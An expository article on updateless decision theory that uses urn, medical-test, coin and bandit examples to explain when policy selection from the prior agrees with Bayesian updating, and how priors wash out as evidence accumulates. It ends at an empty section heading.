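# How the prior of an updateless agent affects its behaviour after abundant evidence

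## Priors, policies and two ways of using evidence

Updateless decision theory is an account of rational choice in which an agent chooses its response to every possible observation using the probabilities it held before observing anything. In the more familiar Bayesian decision theory, the agent revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses using the revised ones. The two theories recommend the same acts in most ordinary problems, but they differ when what an agent does, or would do, in one situation affects what happens in another. In those cases, an updateless agent may keep acting on its original probabilities however much it has learned since.

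### One urn and one bet

Suppose an agent has an urn of four balls and cannot see inside. The urn is either mostly red, with three red balls and one white, or mostly white, with one red and three white. The agent gives probability 3/4 to the mostly red urn and 1/4 to the mostly white one. These numbers are its *prior*, the probabilities an agent assigns to possible worlds before any observation. This example has two possible worlds, one for each kind of urn.

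Someone now draws a ball and shows it to the agent, who may then take or decline a bet. The bet pays $10 if the urn is mostly red and costs $20 if it is mostly white.

A *history* is the full sequence of an agent's observations and acts up to a given moment. When the bet comes up, there are two possible histories, one with a red ball and one with a white ball. Each begins a *branch*, which is one way the observations may go, together with everything that follows. A single branch can include different possible worlds. The red branch, for example, includes worlds with each kind of urn, since either kind can yield a red ball.

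The *branch weight* P(h) is the prior probability that the branch with history h occurs. The probability of a mostly red urn and a red ball is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the probability of a mostly white urn and a red ball is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so P(red) is 10/16. P(white) is the remaining 6/16, with 3/16 from each kind of urn.

*Conditioning* on an observation means ruling out every possibility that the observation excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. After a red ball, 9/16 and 1/16 become 9/10 and 1/10. After a white ball, 3/16 and 3/16 become 1/2 and 1/2. Bayesians call the result the posterior.

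*Expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here, one dollar counts as one unit of utility. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an act for every possible history. With two histories and two acts, the agent has four policies and can rank them using the prior alone.

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Take the bet after red, decline after white | (9 × 10 − 1 × 20) / 16 = 4.375 |
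| Take it after either colour | (12 × 10 − 4 × 20) / 16 = 2.5 |
| Decline it after either colour | 0 |
| Decline after red, take it after white | (3 × 10 − 3 × 20) / 16 = −1.875 |

The policy in the first row is *ex ante optimal*: it has the highest expected utility as judged by the prior, before any observation.

### Two procedures on one prior

An *updating agent* sees the ball, conditions its prior on the colour, and then picks the best act. After red, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the agent takes it. After white, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent declines. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes conditioning as a widely endorsed rule for revising belief, but notes that it has drawn many complaints.

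An *updateless agent* does at each history what the ex ante optimal policy prescribes there. It can work through the four rows before the draw. Its policy is to take the bet if the ball is red and decline if it is white, so it acts as the updating agent does in both branches.

Despite its name, an updateless agent uses evidence. It needs the colour of the ball to know which line of its policy applies, but it never uses the colour to change the weights in the table's sums from sixteenths to tenths. An agent that ignored the ball would have to either always take the bet or never take it, and the better of those policies is worth 2.5, well short of 4.375.

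Both updating and updateless agents can remember their priors. An updating agent can keep its original probabilities and condition them each time on everything it has seen so far. For ordinary evidence, it reaches the same posterior as an agent that revises step by step. Meacham reports that a number of authors want to replace ordinary conditioning with rules that appeal to such original probabilities, or "ur-priors". An agent that follows such a rule never loses its prior, but it still chooses by the conditioned version. An updateless agent can calculate and report that, given a red ball, the urn is mostly red with probability 9/10, but it doesn't use that figure to select its policy.

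### Two posts from 2009

The idea took shape on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of the early work appeared. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the two founding posts to 19 March and 13 August 2009. The first, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), poses a puzzle in which a fair coin determines whether a predictor asks for money or pays those who would have given it if asked. Nesov calculated the value of paying as judged before the toss, with both outcomes equally likely, and found it clearly positive, although after the toss the payment looks like a pure loss. He left open whether paying counts as winning.

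Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced the general rule. It describes an AI's decision algorithm with source code S, which receives an input X containing all of its memories and sensory data and must choose an output Y. The world is a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and the algorithm may be unsure which program that is. If its preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, they can be represented by a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. The algorithm then returns the output with the best expected consequences across all the programs.

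Dai pointed out that this procedure involves no explicit updating. When the algorithm receives X, some programs may neither call it with that input nor depend on its output in any other way. The algorithm can leave these out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others, because they contribute the same amount whatever it does. The procedure departs from Bayesian practice by keeping at full weight any program that never supplies the input X but does depend on the answer to X.

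To show that little is lost elsewhere, Dai added an urn example, based on one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the algorithm must give a probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic rule scores its predictions and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Dai argued that the algorithm should return the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, because that function has the best average score over the possible orders of drawing. In his sample run the forecast starts at 1/2, then falls to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after a second. A Bayesian who conditioned at each step would give the same forecasts, although Dai's procedure involves no conditioning.

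The original post did not contain the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). Dai later added a note saying that the idea "came to be called" that. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists Dai and Nesov as co-inventors, while LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* names only Dai. Judging by the two posts, Nesov contributed the case and the practice of calculating from before the toss, and Dai contributed the general procedure.

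### One act at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's first rule picks an output for the one input that has arrived. He later replaced it with a rule that picks a complete policy, and the literature now calls the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write each in one line. With o for an observation, a for an action, π for the agent's policy, u for utility, and the expectation E taken under the prior, the rules are:

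- UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a).
- UDT 1.1: choose the whole π that maximises E(u | π), then do π(o).

Neither rule conditions on o having occurred. The condition π(o) = a means "my policy maps o to a", which can be true in worlds where o never happens. The choice between prior and posterior is therefore separate from the choice between acts and policies, and UDT 1.0 uses the prior to evaluate single acts.

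That combination can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the press but not of the rules, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Say the agent gives probability q to having pressed green in the other round, whatever it presses now. Green is then worth 10q and red 5(1 − q), so UDT 1.0 presses red whenever q is below 1/3. If the same pessimism holds in both rounds, the agent ends up with $5 where it could have had $10. UDT 1.1 compares the pairs of presses directly, finds green-green at the top, and has no use for q. (Had the two rounds looked identical to the agent, UDT 1.0 would also have chosen green, since one answer would then have settled both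 presses.)

In this example the prior does harm through the agent's beliefs about its own other choices, and choosing a whole policy fixes the problem. UDT 1.1 is therefore the rule that matches the definition of an updateless agent given above. In the formal restatement in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), the algorithm first finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs by a calculation that does not depend on any input, and then applies that mapping.

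Searching over all policies, as UDT 1.1 requires, is feasible only for small problems. Ten draws from an urn with two colours of ball can produce 1,024 sequences, and a single yes-or-no bet after the tenth draw allows 2 to the power of 1,024 policies. Demski and colleagues think it is infeasible to build powerful agents that settle everything in one big computation, so they find UDT 1.0 a more promising starting point for a realistic theory. UDT 1.1 is more useful for judging which acts count as updateless than for finding them.

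Some people think the dispute is merely verbal, because one theory evaluates policies and the other evaluates acts, so each answers its own question correctly. Abram Demski rejects this position in *Coherent Care*. In his view, an agent is a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, and a theory that grades each decision in isolation leaves that out. Whoever is right, the two procedures sometimes produce different acts from the same prior.

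### Washout of belief and washout of behaviour

A second agent faces the first urn with the opposite prior, assigning probability 1/4 to mostly red and 3/4 to mostly white. After seeing one red ball, this agent is at even odds and declines the bet that the first agent takes. One observation is not enough to overcome the difference between their priors.

Now suppose someone draws ten times, putting the ball back after each draw, and offers the bet only at the end. A red ball is three times as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, so each red ball triples the odds in favour of mostly red and each white ball cuts them to a third. Eight reds and two whites multiply the odds by 3 to the sixth power, or 729. The first agent moves from 3:1 to 2,187:1 and the second from 1:3 to 243:1. Both are now more than 99.5 per cent sure that the urn is mostly red and take the bet.

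This loss of a prior's influence as evidence accumulates is called *washout*. Belief washes out when agents with different priors arrive at nearly the same probabilities, and behaviour washes out when they do the same things. Behaviour can wash out before belief. The bet is worth taking at any odds better than 2:1, so after two red balls and no white one, both agents take it, although one puts the odds at 27:1 and the other at 3:1. For updating agents, washout of belief usually brings washout of behaviour, because they choose using the probabilities that have converged. An exception is when the options are so nearly equal in value that a tiny remaining difference in probability changes the choice.

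An updateless agent offers no such guarantee. Its posterior would converge like any other agent's, but it does not choose by its posterior. The prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 remain permanently in the calculation that determines its policy. Yet if the two agents in the ten-draw example are updateless, both of their policies still prescribe taking the bet after eight reds and two whites. The permanent prior makes no difference to their behaviour there, which needs explaining.

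The urn shows part of the reason. What the agent does after a white ball doesn't affect its winnings after a red ball, so it can judge each line of the policy separately. According to Arbital, choosing a policy and updating before acting yield identical policies in normal problems, but may not in some "Newcomblike" problems, typically ones in which a predictor has acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The important feature of such problems is *linked branches*, where the payoff or probability of one branch depends on what the agent does, or would do, in the other. Counterfactual mugging links a cost after one result of the toss to a gain after the other.

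How much the choice of prior matters depends on how common and how strong such links are. Demski observes in *Coherent Care* that a decision problem does not specify a prior, so an updateless agent has to supply its own, and he considers this a real drawback of the theory. He also thinks one of the main open questions for its adherents is what that prior should be in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain. If evidence always removed the prior's influence on behaviour, a poorly chosen prior would cause little more than some early mistakes, but where branches are linked, it could still affect what the agent does after a lifetime of observation.

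## When the original plan and the updated choice agree

In the urn problem, the updating agent and the updateless agent placed the same bets because neither bet affected the other branch. They also agree in a very large class of problems. The proof rests on four premises, which are easy to overlook because everyday decisions nearly always satisfy them.

### A medical test

A doctor has a patient whose prior probability of illness is 0.1. A test is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. Treatment is worth +50 to an ill patient and −10 to a healthy one, who gets only the side effects. Withholding it is worth 0.

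Multiplying these figures gives a prior probability of 0.09 for an ill patient with a positive result, 0.18 for a healthy patient with a positive result, 0.01 for an ill patient with a negative result, and 0.72 for a healthy patient with a negative result. The positive branch therefore has probability 0.27 and the negative branch 0.73. The doctor can choose among four policies.

| Policy | From the positive branch | From the negative branch | Expected utility under the prior |
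|---|---|---|---|
| Treat on a positive only | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always treat | 2.7 | −6.7 | −4 |
| Treat on a negative only | 0 | −6.7 | −6.7 |

An updateless doctor adopts the policy in the top row, while an updating doctor waits for the result before deciding. After a positive result, the probability of illness is 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3, so treatment is worth (50 − 2 × 10) / 3 = 10, and the updating doctor treats. After a negative result, the probability of illness is 1/73, so treatment is worth about −9.2, and the updating doctor withholds it. Both doctors therefore make the same choice for every patient.

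In the middle columns, the 2.7 is the updating doctor's 10 multiplied by the branch weight of 0.27, and the −6.7 is the updating doctor's −9.2 (unrounded) multiplied by 0.73. Multiplying by a positive weight can change the size of a number but not its sign, so an act that beats the alternative within its branch also improves the total.

### The formula and the theorem

Write w for a possible world, u(w, a) for the utility of doing act a in that world, and π(h) for the act that policy π prescribes at history h. To begin with, let the agent make one observation and then act once. The value of a policy under the prior is

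V(π) = Σ_w Σ_h P(w, h) · u(w, π(h)),

where P(w, h) is the prior probability that w is the actual world and h occurs. This is the updateless agent's sum, and it involves no conditioning. But P(w, h) equals P(h) × P(w | h) whenever P(h) is positive, so we can group the terms by history:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h) · U(π(h) | h), with U(a | h) = Σ_w P(w | h) · u(w, a).

U(a | h) is the expected utility of act a after conditioning on h, which an updating agent compares across acts. The formula splits a policy's value into one term for each history, and the act prescribed at a history appears only in that history's term.

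The agreement theorem follows. *A policy is ex ante optimal exactly when, at every history with positive P(h), it prescribes an act with the highest U(a | h).* Suppose a policy does this. Any other policy then has a term no larger at each history, so its sum can't be larger either. Now suppose a policy falls short of the best act at some history h by an amount d. Replacing that one act with the best one leaves every other term alone and raises the total by P(h) × d, so the original policy wasn't optimal. (If P(h) is zero the total doesn't move, and the theorem puts no constraint on the act there.)

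The theorem equates the sets of best acts under the two standards, so agents can still choose differently when acts tie. If treatment harmed a healthy patient by 25 instead of 10, treating after a positive would be worth 0, the same as withholding. One doctor might treat and the other withhold, and both would be acting optimally by either standard. If two acts tied for best at each of two histories, there would be four optimal policies.

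UDT 1.0, which evaluates one act at a time without conditioning on the observation, gives the same answers here. It scores an act after a given observation by adding that branch's term to what the agent expects from the other branches. If the agent doesn't treat its choice in one branch as evidence about its choices in the others, the amount expected from the other branches is the same for every act and doesn't affect the comparison.

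### Changing the weight of a branch

Suppose the prior gave the positive branch a tenth of its original weight, 0.027 instead of 0.27, and gave the negative branch the remaining 0.973. The odds of illness within each branch stay the same, so the positive branch still has one ill patient for every two healthy ones. Treating after a positive now contributes 0.027 × 10 = 0.27 to a policy's value, and withholding still contributes 0. At a weight of 0.9, treating would contribute 9. Treating is the best act after a positive at any weight above zero.

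The weight does affect how the worse policies rank against each other. "Never treat" beats "always treat" in the table, but the order reverses once the positive branch weighs more than about 0.48. The weight would therefore determine the best choice for a doctor who could not see the test result and had to pick one of these two policies. A doctor who sees the result doesn't need to compare them, because they can treat in one branch and withhold in the other.

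The prior odds within a branch do affect the choice. If the prior probability of illness were 0.02, a positive result on the same test would raise it only to about 0.08. Treatment is worth giving only when the probability of illness exceeds 1/6, so both doctors would withhold it. When branches are separate, an agent's prior therefore affects its behaviour only through the odds between worlds that could have produced the same history, and further evidence changes those odds.

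### What the proof needs

The theorem compares two agents with the same prior and the same utilities. Beyond that, it uses four premises:

1. *Separate payoffs*: what the agent gains or loses in a branch depends only on the world and on its acts in that branch.
2. *Independent arrival*: the chance of reaching a history does not depend on what the agent does, or would do, at that history or in any other branch.
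3. *Expected utility*: the value of a policy is a probability-weighted sum of the values of its outcomes.
4. *Perfect recall*: at every history, the agent knows everything it has observed and done so far.

When each act affects the payoff only in its own branch, it appears in only one term of the expected payoff. This no longer holds if an insurer reads the doctor's standing orders and pays 6 to a patient who tests negative if the doctor would have withheld treatment after a positive. Withholding after a positive then adds 0.73 × 6 = 4.38 to the expected payoff through the negative branch, which is more than the 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 that treating adds through the positive branch. The ex ante optimal policy is never to treat, although an updating doctor still finds treatment worth 10 after a positive result. The best policy now also depends on the branch weights, so treating after a positive would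 be optimal again if the positive branch weighed more than 0.375.

Independent arrival makes P(h) a fixed multiplier. A counterexample to a related rule shows what can happen without independent arrival. Savage illustrated the rule in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was, so he decides to buy without knowing. Savage called this rule the *sure-thing principle* and knew of almost no other decision principle that people accept so readily.

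Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, recounts how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city. Suppose the purchase is worth 10 to him whoever wins, a Democratic win is worth −100 to him, and the purchase raises the probability of that win from 0.4 to 0.6. Buying is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 and not buying is worth −40, although he would be glad to own the property under either mayor.

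The theorem can also fail when Jeffrey's buyer acts after the vote rather than before it, if other people foresee what he would do. Suppose the Democrat's backers can tell whether he would buy after a Democratic win, and campaign harder if he would, with the same effect on the odds. A policy of buying after either result is worth −50. Buying only after a Republican win is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, the highest value of the four policies. Yet if the Democrat wins, he would be 10 better off breaking that policy and buying.

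Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the sure-thing principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl considers this far too strict, because it also excludes harmless statistical associations, such as certain kinds of patients being more likely to seek treatment. He requires only that the choice of act not cause a change in the event's probability. For an agent that chooses whole policies, the policy has to pass this test. A policy of buying a property after a vote can fail it, because being known to have that policy can change the vote, even though the purchase itself comes too late to do so.

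Under the expected-utility premise, what happens in one branch doesn't change how much an outcome in another branch counts. In the table for the medical test, changing "withhold" to "treat" after a positive adds 2.7 whether the doctor withholds after a negative (from 0 to 2.7) or treats (from −6.7 to −4). Savage made a version of this a postulate, P2. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are. An agent that judges a policy by its worst case, for example, can violate P2.

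P2 contains the core of the agreement theorem without using any numbers. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) proves that, for any agent with complete and transitive preferences, P2 is equivalent to a rule of case-by-case reasoning. Under this rule, if the possibilities are divided into separate events and one act is at least as good as another on each event, with consequences elsewhere held the same, then it must be at least as good overall.

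Perfect recall matters most when there is more than one decision. Without it, the agent in the button experiment could press red twice. An agent that remembered its first press would match it in the second round. In the first round, it could foresee that pressing green would therefore lead to $10 and pressing red to $5, so it would press green both times.

### Several decisions in a row

Most agents make more than one choice, and their earlier choices affect which situations they face later. The theorem extends to these problems by *backward induction*, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the start.

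A history now contains several observations with the agent's own acts between them. Let P(o | h, a) be the probability that the agent observes o next if it does a at history h, and let W(h) be the most that an agent at h can expect from there on. At a final decision, W(h) is the highest value of U(a | h). At an earlier one,

W(h) = max over a of Σ_o P(o | h, a) · W(h, a, o),

where (h, a, o) is the history that continues h with act a and observation o. An updating agent that plans ahead picks the act that reaches this maximum.

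No policy can do better than W(h) from h onward. This is true by definition at the last decisions. Suppose it is true of every history one step longer than h. A policy that does a at h can then expect at most W(h, a, o) after each observation o, so its expected value at h is at most Σ_o P(o | h, a) · W(h, a, o), which is at most W(h). By induction, no policy has a value under the prior higher than W at the start. The updating agent's plan reaches this value because it takes a maximising act at every step. The product of the observation probabilities along a history is the prior probability of reaching that history when the agent does the acts it contains, so the step-by-step sums equal the single sum that evaluates a whole policy.

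The converse works as before. Suppose an ex ante optimal policy reached some history h with positive probability p and fell short there by d. A better continuation would raise the policy's value by p times d, so the policy would not have been optimal. Separate payoffs and independent arrival ensure that nothing outside the continuation would change. Independent arrival means that the chance of reaching h can depend on the acts that led to h, but not on what the agent would do once it got there or in another branch.

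Bandit problems are a good test because the agent learns only about the slot machines it plays. Suppose an agent has two pulls and two machines. The safe machine always pays 4. The doubtful machine has a prior probability of 1/3 of always paying 10, and otherwise it never pays. A single pull of the doubtful machine has an expected payoff of 10/3, about 3.33, which is less than 4.

| First pull | Second pull | Expected utility under the prior |
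|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | Doubtful after a 10, safe after a 0 | 9.33 |
| Safe | Safe | 8 |
| Safe | Doubtful | 7.33 |
| Doubtful | Safe in either case | 7.33 |
| Doubtful | Doubtful in either case | 6.67 |
| Doubtful | Safe after a 10, doubtful after a 0 | 4.67 |

The updating agent plans the second pull first. After a 10 it would know that the doubtful machine pays, so it would play that machine again and get another 10. After a 0 it would switch and get 4. After playing the safe machine it would have learned nothing and would stay there for another 4. Starting with the safe machine is therefore worth 4 + 4 = 8, and starting with the doubtful one is worth 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 4 = 9.33 on average. The agent plays the doubtful machine first and follows the policy in the top row.

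In this problem, the agent's own act determines the weight of some branches. It has a 1/3 chance of seeing a 10 on the first pull if it tries the doubtful machine and no chance otherwise. The theorem still holds because the agent makes that choice before the branches separate, and what it would do after seeing a 10 doesn't affect whether it sees one. An updating agent that considered only the next payment would choose the safe machine and lose 1.33 on average. The theorem assumes that the agent plans ahead, and this agent would fail to do so, a mistake an agent can make whether or not it updates.

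### The same result in statistics and economics

Savage already treated a policy as a single decision. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and took the first as his subject. Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would have a person choose one plan for their entire life, down to the smallest detail, which he thought ridiculous because no human being could do it. He argued that people who make decisions as they come up are applying the first proverb to small, artificially isolated problems, though he could give no exact rule for isolating them. The agreement theorem gives a partial rule, which is that a person loses nothing by postponing a decision if no other branch depends on what they would choose.

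He also proved a version of the theorem for two acts and one observation. A person who will learn whether an event B occurs and must then choose between f and g has four plans: f either way, g either way, f if B occurs and g otherwise, or g if B occurs and f otherwise. Savage used P2 and an ordering of preferences to show that if an optimal plan prescribes g when B occurs, then g is at least as good as f given B. The four plans are the rows of the medical table when B is a positive result and g is treating.

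In statistics, the two procedures are called normal-form and extensive-form analysis. The normal form ranks complete decision rules before any data arrive, and the extensive form starts from the posterior after each possible result and works back. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a reprint of a 1960s textbook, begins its general theory with these "two basic modes of analysis".

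Economists usually discuss this agreement in terms of two properties. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, defines *dynamic consistency* as the requirement that a plan be optimal by an agent's updated preferences if and only if it is optimal by the earlier ones. *Consequentialism* requires that the updated preferences not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not occur. Expected utility with Bayesian updating has both properties. It also guarantees that free information never hurts, a property Galanis shows to be equivalent to one direction of dynamic consistency. In the doctor's case, the best policy without the test is never to treat, which is worth 0, so the test is worth 2.7.

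*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) qualifies dynamic consistency in the same way as the theorem. A plan that is optimal at a later point must be optimal from any earlier one, but the converse holds only if the agent has a positive probability of reaching the later point from the earlier one. The paper gives the example of an urn of amber, blue and green balls. If the drawn ball is green, the agent receives a prize x whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not green and bets on amber or blue. An agent with ordinary probabilities prefers amber exactly when amber is more likely than blue, both before and after the news and for any value of x.

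Siniscalchi also proves that dynamic consistency is equivalent to P2 and Bayesian updating together, if preferences are complete and transitive and every possible observation matters to the agent. He calls this a "folk theorem", since versions of it go back to Savage, and notes that it depends on consequentialism, which his framework assumes. The framework also fixes in advance which outcome each plan yields in each state of the world, so it cannot include a predictor that responds to what an agent would have done.

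With such a predictor, even an agent that maximises expected utility may be unable to keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. An updateless agent carries out its original plan and so stays dynamically consistent, but its action after one observation may depend on an observation it never made. An updating agent keeps consequentialism but may abandon a plan it would gladly have bound itself to at the start.

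Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The 'Sure-Thing Principle' and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, study agents that judge each later choice by how it fits into the whole plan under their original preferences. If such an agent starts with an optimal plan, it will always want to follow it, which they describe as close to a tautology. The converse can fail, because an agent may have a plan that it can't improve by changing its response to any one signal, although changing several responses together would help, as with the two red presses. They show that every plan that can't be improved one response at a time is optimal if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than P2. Expected utility satisfies this condition, so in separate branches an expected utility agent that corrects one act at a time won't be left with a suboptimal plan.

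Each of the four premises can fail. Counterfactual mugging violates separate payoffs because what the predictor pays after one result of the toss depends on what the agent would do after the other, whether further evidence arrives before or after the toss. Contracts, messages and promises also violate separate payoffs, and often independent arrival, because people decide whether to deal with someone by judging what that person would do later. Copies of an agent can undermine perfect recall because one choice may determine what happens in several places that the agent can't tell apart. An agent's preferences can violate expected utility or separate payoffs if it cares how an outcome compares with what would have happened otherwise. A broad prior may also include remote worlds where the agent is rewarded or punished for what it does in ordinary ones, so that payoffs aren't separate even where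 they seem to be in everyday life. If all four premises hold, the prior affects behaviour only through the odds inside each branch, and evidence can outweigh those odds.

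## How evidence removes the prior's influence in separate branches

In the formula V(π) = Σ_h P(h) · U(π(h) | h), the prior sets both the branch weight P(h) and the odds between the worlds that could have produced h. When branches are separate, the branch weight has no effect on the choice, regardless of the amount of evidence, as in the medical test. The odds between worlds do affect the choice, and their influence fades only as evidence comes in.

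### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.7 or 0.3. After some tosses, an agent must bet $10 at even money on which kind of coin it is, so it should bet on whichever kind it considers more likely. Ada's prior odds that it is a 0.7 coin are 1:9, and Ben's are 1:999. It is a 0.7 coin, so both initially favour the wrong kind.

A head is 7/3 times as likely from a 0.7 coin as from a 0.3 coin. This number is the *likelihood ratio* of a head, and the likelihood ratio of a tail is 3/7. As with the draws from the urn, conditioning on a toss multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. In logarithms, the form in which the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the rule, the multiplication becomes addition:

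log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios.

The prior contributes one fixed number to this sum, and each toss contributes another. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.847 and a tail subtracts 0.847, so the tosses affect the total only through the net heads, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Ada starts at −2.197 and Ben at −6.907, and each switches to betting on the 0.7 coin when the total rises above zero. That takes more than 2.197/0.847 ≈ 2.6 net heads for Ada and 6.907/0.847 ≈ 8.2 for Ben, so Ada switches at three and Ben at nine.

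Ben's prior odds are 111 times as extreme as Ada's, but he needs only three times as many net heads because the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds. An agent with prior odds of one to a million would need 17 net heads and an agent with odds of one to a billion would need 25, so each factor of a thousand adds about eight. A 0.7 coin produces an average of 0.4 net heads per toss, so Ada first reaches three net heads after an average of 7.5 tosses and Ben first reaches nine after 22.5.

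Unfavourable stakes, like an unfavourable prior, increase the evidence an agent needs before betting. If a bet on the 0.7 coin won $10 or lost $90, and Ada and Ben could decline it, they would take it only at posterior odds better than 9:1. This adds 2.197 to the log-odds they need from the evidence, so Ada would need six net heads and Ben eleven.

How fast the prior fades also depends on how much the probabilities of the observations differ between the two worlds. If the coin's probability of heads were either 0.51 or 0.49, Ada would need 55 net heads and Ben 173. A 0.51 coin gives an average of 0.02 net heads per toss, so they would need 2,750 and 8,650 tosses on average. If every observation is equally probable in both worlds, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. Suppose two mints make identical coins and an agent has to bet on which of them made this one. It will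 bet according to its prior however many tosses it sees, even though no branches are linked. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, note that an agent can't be sure of settling on the correct hypothesis if a rival eventually makes the same predictions.

An updateless agent never uses posterior odds to choose, but its bet depends on the same ratio. Suppose three tosses have all landed heads. Ada's prior probability that the coin is a 0.7 coin and lands this way is 0.1 × 0.7³ = 0.0343, and for a 0.3 coin it is 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243. Her policy for three heads is therefore to bet on the 0.7 coin. An updating agent would divide both numbers by their sum, 0.0586, to get 0.585 and 0.415, and would make the same bet. Ada still uses the original 0.1 and 0.9, but three heads favour the 0.7 coin by 12.7 to one, which outweighs the prior odds of nine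 to one against it.

### Acting alike before believing alike

The table compares Ada and Ben as net heads accumulate. The last column is the branch weight that Ada's prior gives the observed tosses, divided by the weight that Ben's prior gives them.

| Net heads | Ada's probability of a 0.7 coin | Ben's probability of a 0.7 coin | Ada's branch weight ÷ Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 1 |
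| 3 | 0.585 | 0.013 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.990 | 0.468 | 47 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 0.672 | 68 |
| 14 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 99 |

Ada and Ben bet on different coins from three to eight net heads. At nine they bet on the same coin, although Ada is almost certain and Ben thinks he has about a one in three chance of losing. Ben needs 14 net heads to become 99 per cent sure. Their bets agree well before their beliefs do because each bet depends only on whether a probability is above or below 1/2.

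The gap between Ada's and Ben's probabilities grows before it shrinks. It is about 0.1 at the start, 0.57 after three net heads, and less than 0.01 after 14. Every toss multiplies both of their odds by the same number, so Ada's odds are always 111 times Ben's. This ratio makes less difference to their probabilities as the odds grow. After 14 net heads, Ben's odds are 142:1 and Ada's are 15,755:1, and both are close to certainty.

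Ada's and Ben's branch weights start out equal because neither agent has seen anything yet. As heads accumulate, the weights diverge, and Ada's approaches 100 times Ben's, which is the ratio of their prior probabilities for a 0.7 coin. This difference does not affect their bets here.

### The merging of opinions

Ada and Ben had only two worlds to consider, but David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, explains and proves it. Let P and Q be two priors over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. After both priors are conditioned on the first n observations, they may still assign different probabilities to events in the rest of the sequence. The theorem says that, with probability one according to Q,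 the largest such difference shrinks to zero as n grows. If P and Q assign probability zero to exactly the same events, this also happens with probability one according to P.

The ratio of branch weights helps explain why. Let Z be the weight that Q gives to the observed history divided by the weight that P gives to it, as in the last column of the table. Z changes whenever the two agents assign different probabilities to the next observation. According to P, however, the expected value of Z after the next observation equals its current value, and a quantity that has this property and never goes below zero converges to a limit with probability one. The condition in the theorem guarantees that, according to Q, this limit is above zero. Once Z has almost stopped changing, the two agents must be making almost the same forecasts. Their beliefs therefore merge when Z becomes stable, even if it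 is far from 1.

An observation can increase the expected distance between the agents' beliefs. In a five-state example from QuantEcon, the distance starts at 0.200. The first observation raises its expected value to 0.233 according to one agent and 0.300 according to the other, and the second reduces the distance to zero.

The condition applies to whole infinite sequences, so it is stricter than it may look. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.30 and another is certain that the probability is 0.75. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, but each gives probability zero to the other's long-run frequency of heads. Neither ever changes their forecast for the next toss, so the forecasts stay 0.45 apart. Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, describes two forecasters who agree perfectly except about two events, each of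 which has a probability of one in a million according to one forecaster and zero according to the other. The theorem does not apply to them. The condition cannot be weakened much, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is essentially necessary for merging.

Sterkenburg and de Heide derive as a corollary that if an agent's prior gives any positive probability, however small, to the hypothesis that generates the data, the agent's forecasts merge with the true probabilities. Ben's 0.001 is such a "grain of the truth". A hypothesis that the prior leaves out keeps probability zero forever, and Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that no agent can include every possible truth, even in theory. An excluded hypothesis also never affects an updateless agent's choice of policy, because a world with prior probability zero adds nothing to the value of any policy. If the coin were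 fair, which Ada and Ben both exclude, the net heads would keep entering and leaving the range from three to eight, and their disagreement would keep recurring.

### Slow convergence and near-ties

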